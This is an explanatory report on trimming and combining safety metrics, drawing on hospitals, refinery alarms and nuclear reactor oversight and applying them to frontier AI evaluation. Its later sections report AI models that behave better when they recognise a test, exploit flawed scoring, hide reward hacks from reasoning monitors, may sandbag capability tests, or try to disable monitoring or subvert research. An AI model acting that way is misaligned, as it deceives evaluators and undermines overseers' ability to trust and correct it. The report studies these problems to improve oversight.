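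These differences mean that a hospital can save money without measuring less. If Johns Hopkins could collect the 26 chart-based metrics electronically at the cost of the existing four, it would save about $830,000 a year, roughly a sixth of its staff costs for reporting. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the hospital may have automated the easiest metrics first. Dropping the four electronic metrics would save less than $8,000. The researchers recommend reducing the number of metrics and moving to electronic ones where possible.

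The estimates depend on what staff at one hospital remembered about the previous year. A smaller hospital might report fewer metrics but spend more on each, because it would have fewer patients and specialists to spread the work over. The study also doesn't show that the $5.6 million was wasted. Of the 162 metrics, 101 concerned patient safety, and one that prevented several deaths could easily justify much of the cost. To find out, a hospital would have to stop collecting some of the metrics and track what happened to its patients.

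### Dutch intensive care units that measured less

*Putting measurement on a diet* (Zegers, Verhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven Dutch hospitals tried to cut the number of quality indicators in their intensive care units. Clinicians in such units had been spending 52 minutes per shift recording quality data. More than half of these records were mainly for accountability to others, and only a quarter were mainly for improving care. Zegers and colleagues found 122 indicators in use. They removed duplicates and obviously irrelevant ones, then asked a panel of doctors, nurses, former patients and relatives to choose from the remaining 69, which produced a core set of 17.

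The 17 measures replaced more than 17 old ones, because the panel merged several. It combined five ways of counting or discussing incidents into one measure of how often a unit had learned from a serious incident and made an improvement. The merged measure probably gives a better idea of whether the unit is getting safer, but it makes it harder to see which kind of incident is becoming more common.

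In *Reducing administrative burden by implementing a core set of quality indicators*, Hesselink, Verhage and colleagues (2024) tested the short list between May 2021 and June 2023. They told clinicians in the seven units to record data only for the core set. The clinicians answered questionnaires about their paperwork and their enjoyment of work at three points during the study. A national registry supplied data on deaths and readmissions to intensive care.

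By the end, the typical time spent on documentation had fallen from 60 minutes a day to 30. Clinicians also reported fewer unnecessary tasks, though almost a third still reported some. Hesselink and colleagues found no significant change in readmissions or in standardised mortality, which compares the number of deaths with the number expected for patients who were that ill. Enjoyment of work didn't change significantly either.

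The time saving is the most convincing result because it is large and follows directly from the instruction to record less. Its exact size is less certain because the response rate fell from 60% (390 replies) on the first questionnaire to 40% (236 replies) on the last. The true saving was smaller than it looks if the people with the most paperwork were too busy to reply, but larger if people stopped replying because paperwork no longer bothered them.

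The evidence that patients came to no harm is weaker. No units kept the full list for comparison, and the study began during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quality improvement of Dutch ICUs from 2009 to 2021* (2023) shows that Dutch intensive care had been improving until 2019 and that the pandemic disrupted the trend. Care might have improved for unrelated reasons as the pandemic eased, which could have hidden some harm from the shorter list.

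Seven units may also have too few patients to reveal a moderate effect. In an invented example, the units together treat 5,000 patients a year, of whom 600 die. If the shorter list raised deaths by 10%, to 660, a standard comparison of the two years would miss the increase more than half the time. Hesselink and colleagues had data from more than two points in time, which helps, but "no significant change" could still hide an increase in deaths that any hospital would consider serious. They slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the core set saves time "without negatively affecting" mortality or readmissions.

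Mortality and readmissions were also on the short list, so the units were still paying attention to them. Any harm from the reform might be more likely to appear in something the units had stopped recording, such as whether staff followed hand hygiene rules. A fairer test would have had independent observers check a sample of the abandoned measures a year later.

An AI company could copy and improve this design. Half of its safety teams could report only a core set of indicators for six months while the others kept reporting the full list, and outside testers could look for problems in both groups' models. The company should be more careful about copying the choice of indicators. The Dutch panel rejected some measures, including infections from lines inserted into patients' veins, because the events were too rare to guide improvement. That makes sense for a unit learning from its everyday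 work, but in AI, rare events may be the main reason to measure.

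## Accident reports and operating experience from hazardous industries

As with frontier AI, the worst failures at refineries and nuclear reactors are rare but can be catastrophic. After one, official investigators often reconstruct what the staff could see beforehand and why they missed it. Their reports are good evidence that warnings can get lost among other warnings, but they can't show how often this happens, because there are no official reports on the times when operators found the right alarm among hundreds.

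### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traced the accident to a valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel and couldn't get out. The excess went into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and filled a drum there until the drum's outlet pipe broke.

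In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had 275 alarms to read, acknowledge and act on, or one every 2.4 seconds. They missed the warning that the flare drum was filling up. They also didn't realise that the valve was shut, and their screens had no overview of the process that might have made them suspect it.

HSE recommended that refineries make safety-critical alarms easy to tell apart from the rest and have no more alarms than an operator can monitor. It added that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on someone responding to an alarm. But HSE also wanted displays to include an overview, such as a comparison of how much material enters and leaves each part of the process. This extra metric might have revealed the problem hours earlier.

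Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. The trouble had been building since the morning, not just in the last 11 minutes, and HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a change to the flare system that nobody had fully assessed, and the decision to keep running equipment that staff should have shut down.

### Limits on alarms

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published EEMUA 191, guidance on alarm systems whose most important rule is that every alarm must have a defined response. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* similarly defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the message belongs in a log. According to HSE's guidance page *Why is alarm management an issue?*, operators also need enough time to respond before the situation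 gets worse.

EEMUA 191 also suggests how many alarms an operator can handle and how to divide them by priority. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares these recommendations with actual rates in several industries:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
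| Peak alarms per 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Low / medium / high priority | 80 / 15 / 5% | 25 / 40 / 35% | 25 / 40 / 35% | 25 / 40 / 35% |

The figures for actual alarm rates are rough: 2,000 alarms a day is about 14 every ten minutes, not eight. But such errors are too small to explain the gap between recommendation and practice. If a high-priority alarm is as likely to sound as any other, an operator at a plant that follows the guidance gets about seven high-priority alarms a day, while one at a typical power plant gets 700. That is about one every two minutes, too many for the label "high priority" to help anyone decide what to do first.

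The operators at Milford Haven faced about 250 alarms per ten minutes, 25 times the recommended peak, but the table shows an even higher peak for the power industry. Alarm floods this bad apparently happen without causing an explosion, perhaps because automatic systems usually shut the equipment down or because most of the alarms have one harmless cause. Someone who had read only the accident report would probably overestimate the danger of a single alarm flood.

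A limit on the number of alarms can also become a target. A plant manager could meet it by deleting alarms at random or by delaying the point at which they sound, so that fewer go off. The rule about defined responses is harder to abuse because it requires a reason for keeping or removing each alarm.

### Sixteen indicators and a published response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a short list of indicators since 2000, when it introduced its Reactor Oversight Process. The previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent, subjective and hard for outsiders to follow.

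Every three months, the company that runs a reactor sends the NRC a set of performance indicators. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public indicators. Three cover events that could start an accident, six cover the systems that would limit one, two cover the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and five cover emergency planning and radiation exposure. The NRC also has security indicators, which it keeps secret to avoid helping an attacker.

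One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (about 80% of a year). A reactor that shut down twice in 3,500 hours has a rate of four. The NRC compares each indicator with fixed thresholds and gives it a colour. Green means performance is within the expected range, white means it is outside that range, yellow means the safety margin has shrunk slightly, and red means the margin has shrunk significantly.

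Inspectors look for problems that the indicators don't cover and check that the company's figures are accurate. At least two inspectors work permanently at each site. When they find a problem, the NRC estimates how much it adds to the risk of an accident and gives the finding a colour too.

A published table, the Action Matrix, then determines how the NRC responds. The current version appears in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

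| Column | Indicators and findings | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green, apart from white findings that the company identified itself | Carries out the normal inspections |
| 2 | One or more other whites | Adds an inspection; a branch chief or division director meets the company |
| 3 | One yellow | Adds a broader inspection; the head of the regional office meets senior managers |
| 4 | Two or more yellows, or one red | Examines the whole plant and its safety culture; the commissioners meet senior managers |
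| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Orders the plant to shut down |

In the matrix, 15 good indicators can't cancel out a red one, as they could in a composite score that averages everything. The matrix also leaves room for judgement at the top. The NRC puts a reactor in Column 5 when it no longer has reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public, and no combination of colours does this automatically. In Column 4, the agency must set out the company's promised improvements in a formal letter, but most of its stronger powers are optional. The colours mainly determine how closely the NRC scrutinises a reactor and how senior the officials involved must be. Staff who want to depart from the matrix need permission from the agency's top manager, who must inform the commissioners.

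The manual addresses several problems with combining metrics. If a broken pump causes both a white indicator and a white finding, the NRC normally counts the problem only once, although it counts both indicators when the same failure turns two of them white. If an indicator turns white and then returns to green, the reactor stays in Column 2 until inspectors are satisfied that the company has dealt with the cause, so the company can't just wait for the figure to improve. The NRC also looks for patterns among minor findings. When a site has at least 20 findings in a year that involve human performance, the NRC raises the pattern with the company, even if every finding was green.

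Outsiders can follow all this over decades. *Reactor Performance* (2024), a compilation by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, lists every reactor's column from late 2000 to the end of 2023.

### What the indicators missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water.

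The plant's public indicators were green, including the one for leaks from the reactor's cooling system, because this leak was slow. Leakage from unknown places had risen but remained well below the limit of one gallon a minute. A much lower limit might have caught the leak but also caused more false alarms at other reactors, as with the 50 tests at the invented AI company.

Other signs included rust that kept clogging the filters of a radiation monitor, boric acid that built up on the building's air coolers, and a photograph from 2000 that showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. People at the plant saw these signs but didn't connect them. None was an indicator, so they could move the plant to another column only if inspectors recognised the problem and rated it white or worse.

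The list of indicators at Davis-Besse was short and left out the best evidence, whereas at Milford Haven the warning was lost in a long list. This is a serious objection to relying on a core set alone. Adding indicators wouldn't have been an easy solution, though, because before the accident few people would have proposed tracking how often staff change a filter.

The discovery came about because operators of other reactors found cracks in similar nozzles in 2001, and the NRC told the owners of vulnerable plants to inspect theirs. It wanted the inspections done by the end of the year but let Davis-Besse keep running until mid-February. No indicator could have prevented this delay, because the NRC already had a good warning when it gave the company more time.

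By the time the NRC gave the failure a red rating, the plant had been shut down for over a year. According to the manual's revision history, a task force on the lessons of Davis-Besse led the agency to make more use of independent assessments in 2004, and in 2006 the agency gave more attention to safety culture. It now expects a company in Column 4 to have outsiders assess whether its staff feel able to raise concerns and whether managers act on them. Inspectors also began to check specifically for boric acid corrosion. These changes mostly added to what people investigate rather than to the figures they report.

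### Twenty-five years of mostly green

The indicators now rarely change colour. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1 for 2025 and the other five in Column 2, as Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* records. The average yearly number of indicators rated white or worse was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

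Much of the improvement is probably real. The number of "precursors", events or faults that could have led to a serious accident, fell by about 60% over 25 years, and unplanned shutdowns have roughly halved. But every indicator that left green in the past ten years involved a sudden disturbance in a plant's operation. This suggests that most of the 16, including the leakage indicator, have been green at every reactor for a decade. They no longer help distinguish a good plant from a mediocre one, but they may still be worth keeping if they would respond to a real decline.

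In 2025, NRC staff planned to develop a new set of indicators with wider coverage and then cut any inspections the indicators made unnecessary. They soon dropped the idea, partly because the industry pointed out that the agency already had access to plant data that could guide inspections. They instead proposed changes to the inspections themselves that would cut inspection hours by 38%, from about 2,000 a year at a typical site. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memo from March, approved the new programme with some modifications.

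The case for the cuts is reasonable. Of the 84 findings rated white or worse between 2015 and 2024, 65% came from problems that became obvious without an inspection or from inspectors following up on events and known problems. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation safety. Large scheduled inspections of reactor engineering seem to have rarely uncovered anything serious. They may still have prevented problems if companies fixed faults because they knew inspectors were coming. The figures can't show whether this happened.

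Two of the cuts look riskier. Staff recommended spending fewer hours on boric acid corrosion, citing the industry's record and a survey of inspectors. They also ended the separate procedure for checking the companies' indicators, moving parts of it into other inspections, because it had rarely found an error large enough to change a reactor's column. A good record is a weaker reason to end a check if the check may have helped produce it. NHS managers misreported waiting times when nobody systematically checked the data.

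The NRC also simplified the matrix. Previously, three white ratings in the same area could move a reactor to Column 3. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) argued that white problems are too minor to justify such a move, and that no reactor had moved to Column 3 this way since 2015. The commissioners agreed in January 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). But if the old rule never applied, keeping it would have added almost no work. The new matrix puts a reactor with six minor problems in different systems in Column 2, though it may be in worse shape than a reactor with a single yellow rating.

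The same decision stopped white findings from counting against a company that identifies the problem itself. About 20% of recent white findings might have qualified. The change gives staff less reason to hide bad news, which Behn also described as a danger in public agencies. AI companies and their regulators should probably study this change first.

The NRC's commissioners ordered a review of the combined effects of all these changes, with a target date of December 2028. That is more than English councils got when Pickles abolished their indicators. But the NRC is changing the rules for every reactor at about the same time, so the review will have no comparison group, as in England.

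### How much applies to AI

AI companies could adopt the rule about defined responses almost unchanged. Staff could ask, for each metric they send to the board, what anyone would do if it doubled. If nobody has an answer, the metric should stay with the engineers.

The recommended alarm rates are much less useful for a release decision. A refinery operator has minutes to respond, whereas a company deciding on a release has days or weeks and can study the results in any order. The rates are more relevant to monitoring AI systems as they run, where someone has to read the alerts, as with OpenAI's monitoring. Even ten alerts in ten minutes could be too many, since judging what an AI agent was trying to do takes longer than reading that a tank is nearly full.

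A regulator could copy the structure of the Action Matrix by publishing in advance which results lead to an inspection and which require a meeting with the chief executive, but it couldn't set thresholds the way the NRC does. The NRC can draw on roughly 2,500 reactor-years of operation since 2000 and on models of how one broken part leads to an accident. A shutdown also means much the same thing now as it did 20 years ago. But AI companies often replace their models within months, and a test that was hard for one model may be easy for the next. Nobody can yet say how much a rise from 70% to 78% on a set of security exercises adds to the risk of a real attack.

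AI regulators may need inspectors even more than the NRC does. The NRC's staff at Davis-Besse missed the hole even though engineers had known for decades that boric acid corrodes steel. With AI, some important ways to fail may be unknown, so a fixed list of metrics is likely to have larger gaps. The four organisations that OpenAI has invited to examine its models on site could help fill those gaps, but they are there by agreement with the company, whereas the NRC's inspectors have a legal right to enter a plant.

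The cracks at other reactors are a reason for AI companies to share what they find. If one company reports that its model can disable a common kind of monitoring, the others could test their own models for the same ability within days. They would learn more from that report than from another hundred pages of their own models' results on the usual tests.

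## Studies of overlap and how to choose a short list

In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, drawing partly on the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. Three weeks later, METR (2026) assessed the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2. Its main finding was that the new model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, based mostly on one task, a questionnaire and an interview. Relying on so little evidence may have been reasonable, because 212 benchmarks might measure only a handful of separate things. A company that wants a shorter list needs a rough idea of how many separate things its benchmarks measure.

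### Why 50 tests can be worth two

Suppose the invented company runs N tests of the same danger and averages the results. Each result is the true level of danger plus an error. If the errors are unrelated, they tend to cancel out, but if they rise and fall together, they don't. Correlation, written r, measures this on a scale where 0 means that two errors are unrelated and 1 means that they move exactly together. If all the errors have the same typical size and every pair has the same correlation, the average is as accurate as this number of independent tests:

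effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance, a standard measure of how widely errors spread. If each test's error has variance s², the average error of n independent tests has variance s²/n. The average error of N correlated tests has variance s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, because each error is also correlated with the N − 1 others. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number.

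With 50 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 50 / 25.5, or 1.96, so the company has learned about as much from its 50 tests as it would from two independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 10 tests | 50 tests | 200 tests | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 8.47 | 9.57 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

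The effective number of tests cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between the tests' errors, however many tests the company adds. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 50 tests to 200 raises the effective number by only 0.03. Adding one test of the same quality whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises it by 1, if the company gives that test enough weight in the average.

Real tests usually come in clusters. Suppose the 50 tests cover five dangers, with ten tests for each, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8 within a danger and 0 between dangers. Each group of ten gives as much information as 1.22 independent tests, so the whole set is equivalent to about 6.1. If the company keeps one test for each danger, it has five independent tests, so it has dropped 90% of its tests but lost less than a fifth of the information. But if it keeps five tests that all concern hacking,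 it learns nothing about the other four dangers.

In practice, r is hard to find because nobody can observe the errors directly. Researchers usually calculate how closely the scores on two tests agree across many models, but two tests may agree because they have the same errors or because both are right. If a set of automated exercises and an attack by human experts rank ten models in the same order, the second result adds little to the ranking but gives the company a reason to trust the first.

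Small samples also make overlap hard to measure. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5 across 20 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77. If the errors of 50 tests were correlated at 0.07, the tests would be equivalent to about 11 independent ones, but at 0.77 they would be equivalent to little more than one. A company with only a few major models should therefore treat any effective number of tests as a rough guide.

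The best-known study of overlap among safety tests is *Safetywashing* by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). They took the scores of dozens of language models on a range of capability benchmarks and found the single combination that explained the most variation between models. They then measured how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with this general capability score. Tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics correlated strongly with it, while tests of bias correlated much less. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of knowledge useful for weapons.

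A developer could therefore present a better truthfulness score as progress in safety when it had only built a more capable model. Truthfulness still matters, but the score adds little for a reader who already knows how capable the model is. The models in the study are long out of date and the correlations may have changed, but a company could easily repeat the calculation with scores it already has.

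### When every test makes the same mistake

A model that recognises tests can bias many results at once. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card, which reports that test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect something it did.

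Suppose a model would leak private data in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 43% of tests and never leaks anything in those. Its measured rate will settle at 5.7%. After 100 tests, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate of 10% is still plausible. After 10,000 tests, the margin is less than half a point, so the company would be confident in a figure that is little more than half the true rate.

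Anthropic can't correct for this unless it knows how awareness changes behaviour. The main complaint in cheema's post is that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The criticism seems fair. The 43% is a good reason to distrust the alignment results, but readers can't tell from it whether those results are slightly or badly wrong.

One small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot where it could cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

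The same post shows how a whole set of tests can mislead. On an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and almost never on most of the honeypots. The next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, the model exploited them. The post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, exaggerates and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, so the exact rates may be inaccurate. Still, one test of a different kind raised a doubt that more honeypots probably would not have.

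Hiring a second tester may not solve the problem, because a model can recognise two organisations' tests equally well. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Meta's model Muse Spark named both METR and Apollo Research in its reasoning during Apollo's tests, and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". Removing test awareness during training may also be difficult. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes filtering out examples in which a model mentioned being tested, but awareness still rose over a short training run.

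Capability tests have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. This makes a model look more capable than it is, which is usually a safer error than making it look better behaved. But a model that recognised a test of dangerous skills could hide its ability by doing badly on purpose.

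Bias in behavioural tests can also make a model look worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* (2026) contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo found that reasoning about being tested made a model take fewer covert actions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle or a game. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* also found that the effect differed between models. A company therefore can't apply a correction measured on one model to the next.

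A developer can try to measure the effect of test awareness each time it runs the tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a way to find the internal activity associated with test awareness, and to strengthen or weaken it while watching how the model behaves. Running the same 50 tests with awareness turned up and down would reveal more about the error they share than adding another 50. Some doubt would remain, because researchers may not find every internal sign of awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

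### A second metric that earned its place

One example of a metric that looked redundant until it was needed comes from Google. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of "reward hacking", or taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning during training.

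Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. The frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judged by word frequency alone, the result would have looked like a success. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

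Suppose the model started with 100 hacks, about 11 of them silent. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the suspicious features, it would end with 126, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacking would have roughly quadrupled while the simplest metric improved by more than half.

At the start of the run, the model openly mentioned about 89% of its hacks. Anyone looking for overlap at that point could reasonably have concluded that checking both the reasoning and the solutions was wasteful. The two metrics began to disagree only when training put pressure on one of them. A low effective number is therefore a weak reason to drop a metric if the remaining one might become a target, because past correlations were measured before anyone was trying to change the score.

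This was a small run, not used for any model that Google released, and the figures may not apply to larger runs. Automated searches for suspicious code and words can also be wrong. Still, the case supports keeping one metric of what a model writes and another of what it does, even when the two normally agree.

### From good indicators to a good set

A company can use overlap to find tests to consider dropping, but not to find tests that are missing. Cheng cites Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This skill may help a model hide its intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. Nobody knew the model had this skill when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures the skill didn't exist yet.

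Healthcare researchers have spent longer studying how to choose a set of indicators. *What makes a good quality indicator set?* (Schang, Blotenberg and Boywitt, 2021) reviews 62 studies, starting from the premise that a collection of valid indicators is not necessarily a valid set. It proposes three criteria: the set should cover every important part of what it claims to measure, the number of indicators for each part should match that part's importance, and no indicator should be irrelevant. Only nine of the 62 studies addressed all three.

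| What the studies considered | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the important parts | 71% |
| Involving the people affected | 69% |
| No irrelevant indicators | 50% |
| Proportional representation | 31% |
| The purpose of measuring | 26% |
| Cost of measurement | 21% |
| Size of the set | 15% |
| Avoiding redundancy | 13% |

People who design indicator sets seem much more likely to consult others than to state the set's purpose. That may help explain why lists grow, since nobody can judge whether an indicator is irrelevant without knowing that purpose. But the review counts what researchers discussed and doesn't show that sets meeting the criteria led to better care.

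Coverage applies well to AI. A company can list the ways its model could cause serious harm and check that it has at least one good test for each. Proportional representation matters most when someone averages the results or judges a risk by the number of tests for it. If each danger has its own threshold and response, one excellent test for a grave danger may be enough, and nine more added to reflect its importance would mostly overlap.

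These criteria can conflict with cost. Testing what a model knows about biology costs much less than running a trial in which people attempt laboratory work with its help. A company that picks the best value for money could end up with ten knowledge tests and no trial. Schang and colleagues advise settling such trade-offs according to what the measurement is for. If the purpose is to decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the company should probably pay for the trial and drop most of the knowledge tests.

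*Purpose, Subject, and Consumer* (Hysong, O'Mahen and colleagues, 2022) offers a simple first filter: before adopting a measure, an organisation should be able to state its purpose, whose performance it measures, and who will use it to make a decision. If any answer is vague, the organisation should leave the measure out. This resembles the rule that every refinery alarm needs a defined response, but it also allows measures that help people learn.

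In their invented example, the head of a hospital department wants better care for the money and more attention to patients' needs. Patients' overall satisfaction scores help her judge the department but are of little use to an individual doctor, who can't tell from them what to change. A measure of how well each doctor communicates would help the doctor but add little to her view of the whole department. She and the doctor need different short lists, even though they work in the same place and share several measures. Hysong and colleagues haven't tested whether their filter improves care, but it takes little effort to apply.

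### A short list for automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for a danger that is hard to capture with one test. As AI does more of AI research and development, progress may speed up while humans lose track of what their systems are doing. The metrics are meant to show how much of the work AI does, how fast AI is advancing, and whether oversight keeps up. For oversight, the paper distinguishes between the capacity to oversee the work, the oversight people actually carry out, and the amount needed.

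Each of these five quantities has at least three metrics, so the set has good coverage, but it is less balanced. The researchers classify ten of the 14 metrics as helping to show how much of the work AI does, and only three as helping to show the capacity for oversight.

Covering all five quantities is only useful if each metric measures what it stands for reasonably directly. A company could cover all five with just two metrics, because the number and performance of human researchers count toward four of them and any metric of how much oversight is needed would cover the fifth. This would be a poor short list because staff numbers are too indirect a measure. A company may cut staff because it is short of money, and as Chan and colleagues point out, it may keep hiring until automation is almost complete because people still do the parts that AI can't.

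Ease of collection is also a poor guide to which metrics to choose. Three of the metrics that the researchers rate as highly feasible are AI's scores on research tasks, tests for misaligned behaviour, and surveys of staff. A company that chose only these would have test results, which can be biased if the AI knows it is being tested, and staff opinions, which may be wrong, but no record of errors in real work. The researchers rate metrics of such errors as harder to collect and more sensitive, because they could embarrass the company.

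A better short list might mix easy and difficult metrics:

| Metric | What it adds | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on safety and capability research tasks | Whether safety research is keeping pace | High | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | How much work and oversight people still do | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Capacity for oversight | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
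| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Whether people are catching errors | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight is needed | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

The ratings come from Chan and colleagues, but this short list is only an illustration. The list leaves out their survey of how much AI influences major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. The question is important, but the answers would be subjective, and staff might play down AI's role to protect their reputations. A company that already keeps good records of such decisions might reasonably include the survey.

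Some metrics on this list make sense only together. Suppose oversight catches 50% of staged sabotage and finds six real attempts in a year. If real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, there were about 12. The next year, oversight catches 90% of staged sabotage and finds nine real attempts, which suggests there were about ten. Detected attempts have risen by half, but the real number has probably fallen. A board that saw only the number of detected attempts might punish the team that had improved the monitoring.

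The choice also depends on who will use the list. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report four metrics to governments in confidence: AI's role in major decisions, attempts at subversion, how companies divide their computing power between activities, and the share of their research spending that goes on computing. They suggest that companies might report some of these as industry totals to protect trade secrets. But if three companies had one, one and 40 attempts at subversion, a regulator who saw only the total of 42 would not know which company to inspect.

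Outside researchers have fewer options, but they can use public sources to estimate the number of AI researchers and the use of computing power, as a rough check on what companies report. The paper proposes the metrics and carefully discusses their weaknesses, but it doesn't show that they would work as intended, because it doesn't test whether collecting them at a company leads to better decisions.

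### When to retire a test

Capability tests become less informative as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. It said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on its tests, earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic. When tests are too easy to measure a model's limits, an outside evaluator can become more dependent on the company it is evaluating.

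A company could set rules for retirement in advance, so that nobody can drop a test just because the result is inconvenient:

| What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The strongest models score near the maximum | Replace the test with a harder one |
| The answers have leaked | Stop using the score and review past results |
| A cheaper test gives nearly the same result | Run the expensive one only occasionally |
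| A test for a rare danger has never found anything | Keep it, but report it only if it does |

When replacing a test, the company should run the old and new versions together on at least two or three models. Otherwise, a fall from 95% on the old test to 40% on the new one could mean either that the model is less capable or that the questions are harder. The company should also record why it retired the old test and under what conditions it would bring the test back. If a later model behaves strangely, engineers may want to know whether the retired test would have detected the problem.

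A test that every model passes needs more care. If it measures a skill, a perfect score may mean that the test is too easy to detect further progress. If it checks that a model doesn't try to disable its monitoring, a perfect score is the desired result, and a single failure would be important. The overlap formula can't assess this second kind of test, because a result that never changes has no measurable correlation with other results.

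A long run of good results is weaker evidence than it looks. If each new model has a 2% chance of a certain serious fault, ten models in a row have an 82% chance of all passing a perfect test for it. Even after 30 passes, a fault rate of nearly 10% per model is still plausible. An AI company therefore has more reason than the Dutch hospitals did to keep measuring rare events.

The company doesn't have to keep every such test. If a test costs $20,000 for each model and has a 2% chance of finding the fault, the company spends an average of $1 million for each fault it finds. That is cheap if the fault would let a model break into a hospital's systems, but expensive if it would only cause some rude answers. The company could halve the cost by testing every second model, though it might miss a dangerous model among those it skips.

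## Turning many results into one judgement

A company can choose its tests well and still combine the results badly. Whoever decides on a release has to turn several results into one answer, and the method affects the answer, how often it is wrong, and how easily an outsider can dispute it. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is an unusually detailed example. The company moved from preset levels to long written arguments, and by November outsiders were disputing whether it had crossed one of its own thresholds.

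### Four methods and one alarming result

Suppose the invented company runs five tests on a new model and reports each result as a percentage of the threshold for that danger, so a score of 100 or more is a breach. The model scores 60 for hacking, 55 for help with biological weapons, 50 for sabotage, 45 for manipulation and 140 for switching off its own monitoring.

An equally weighted average gives 70, which looks comfortably safe. The monitoring result would have to reach 290 before the average reached 100. The company could give the monitoring test more weight, but it would need 54% of the total weight to bring the average to 100, and the company would have to guess beforehand which of the five results would be alarming.

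Acting on any breach catches the problem at once but causes more false alarms. A fixed table of responses, like the one the NRC uses for reactors, can reduce their effect. The company's table might require a second, independent test after any breach, and a halt to the release only if that test is also positive.

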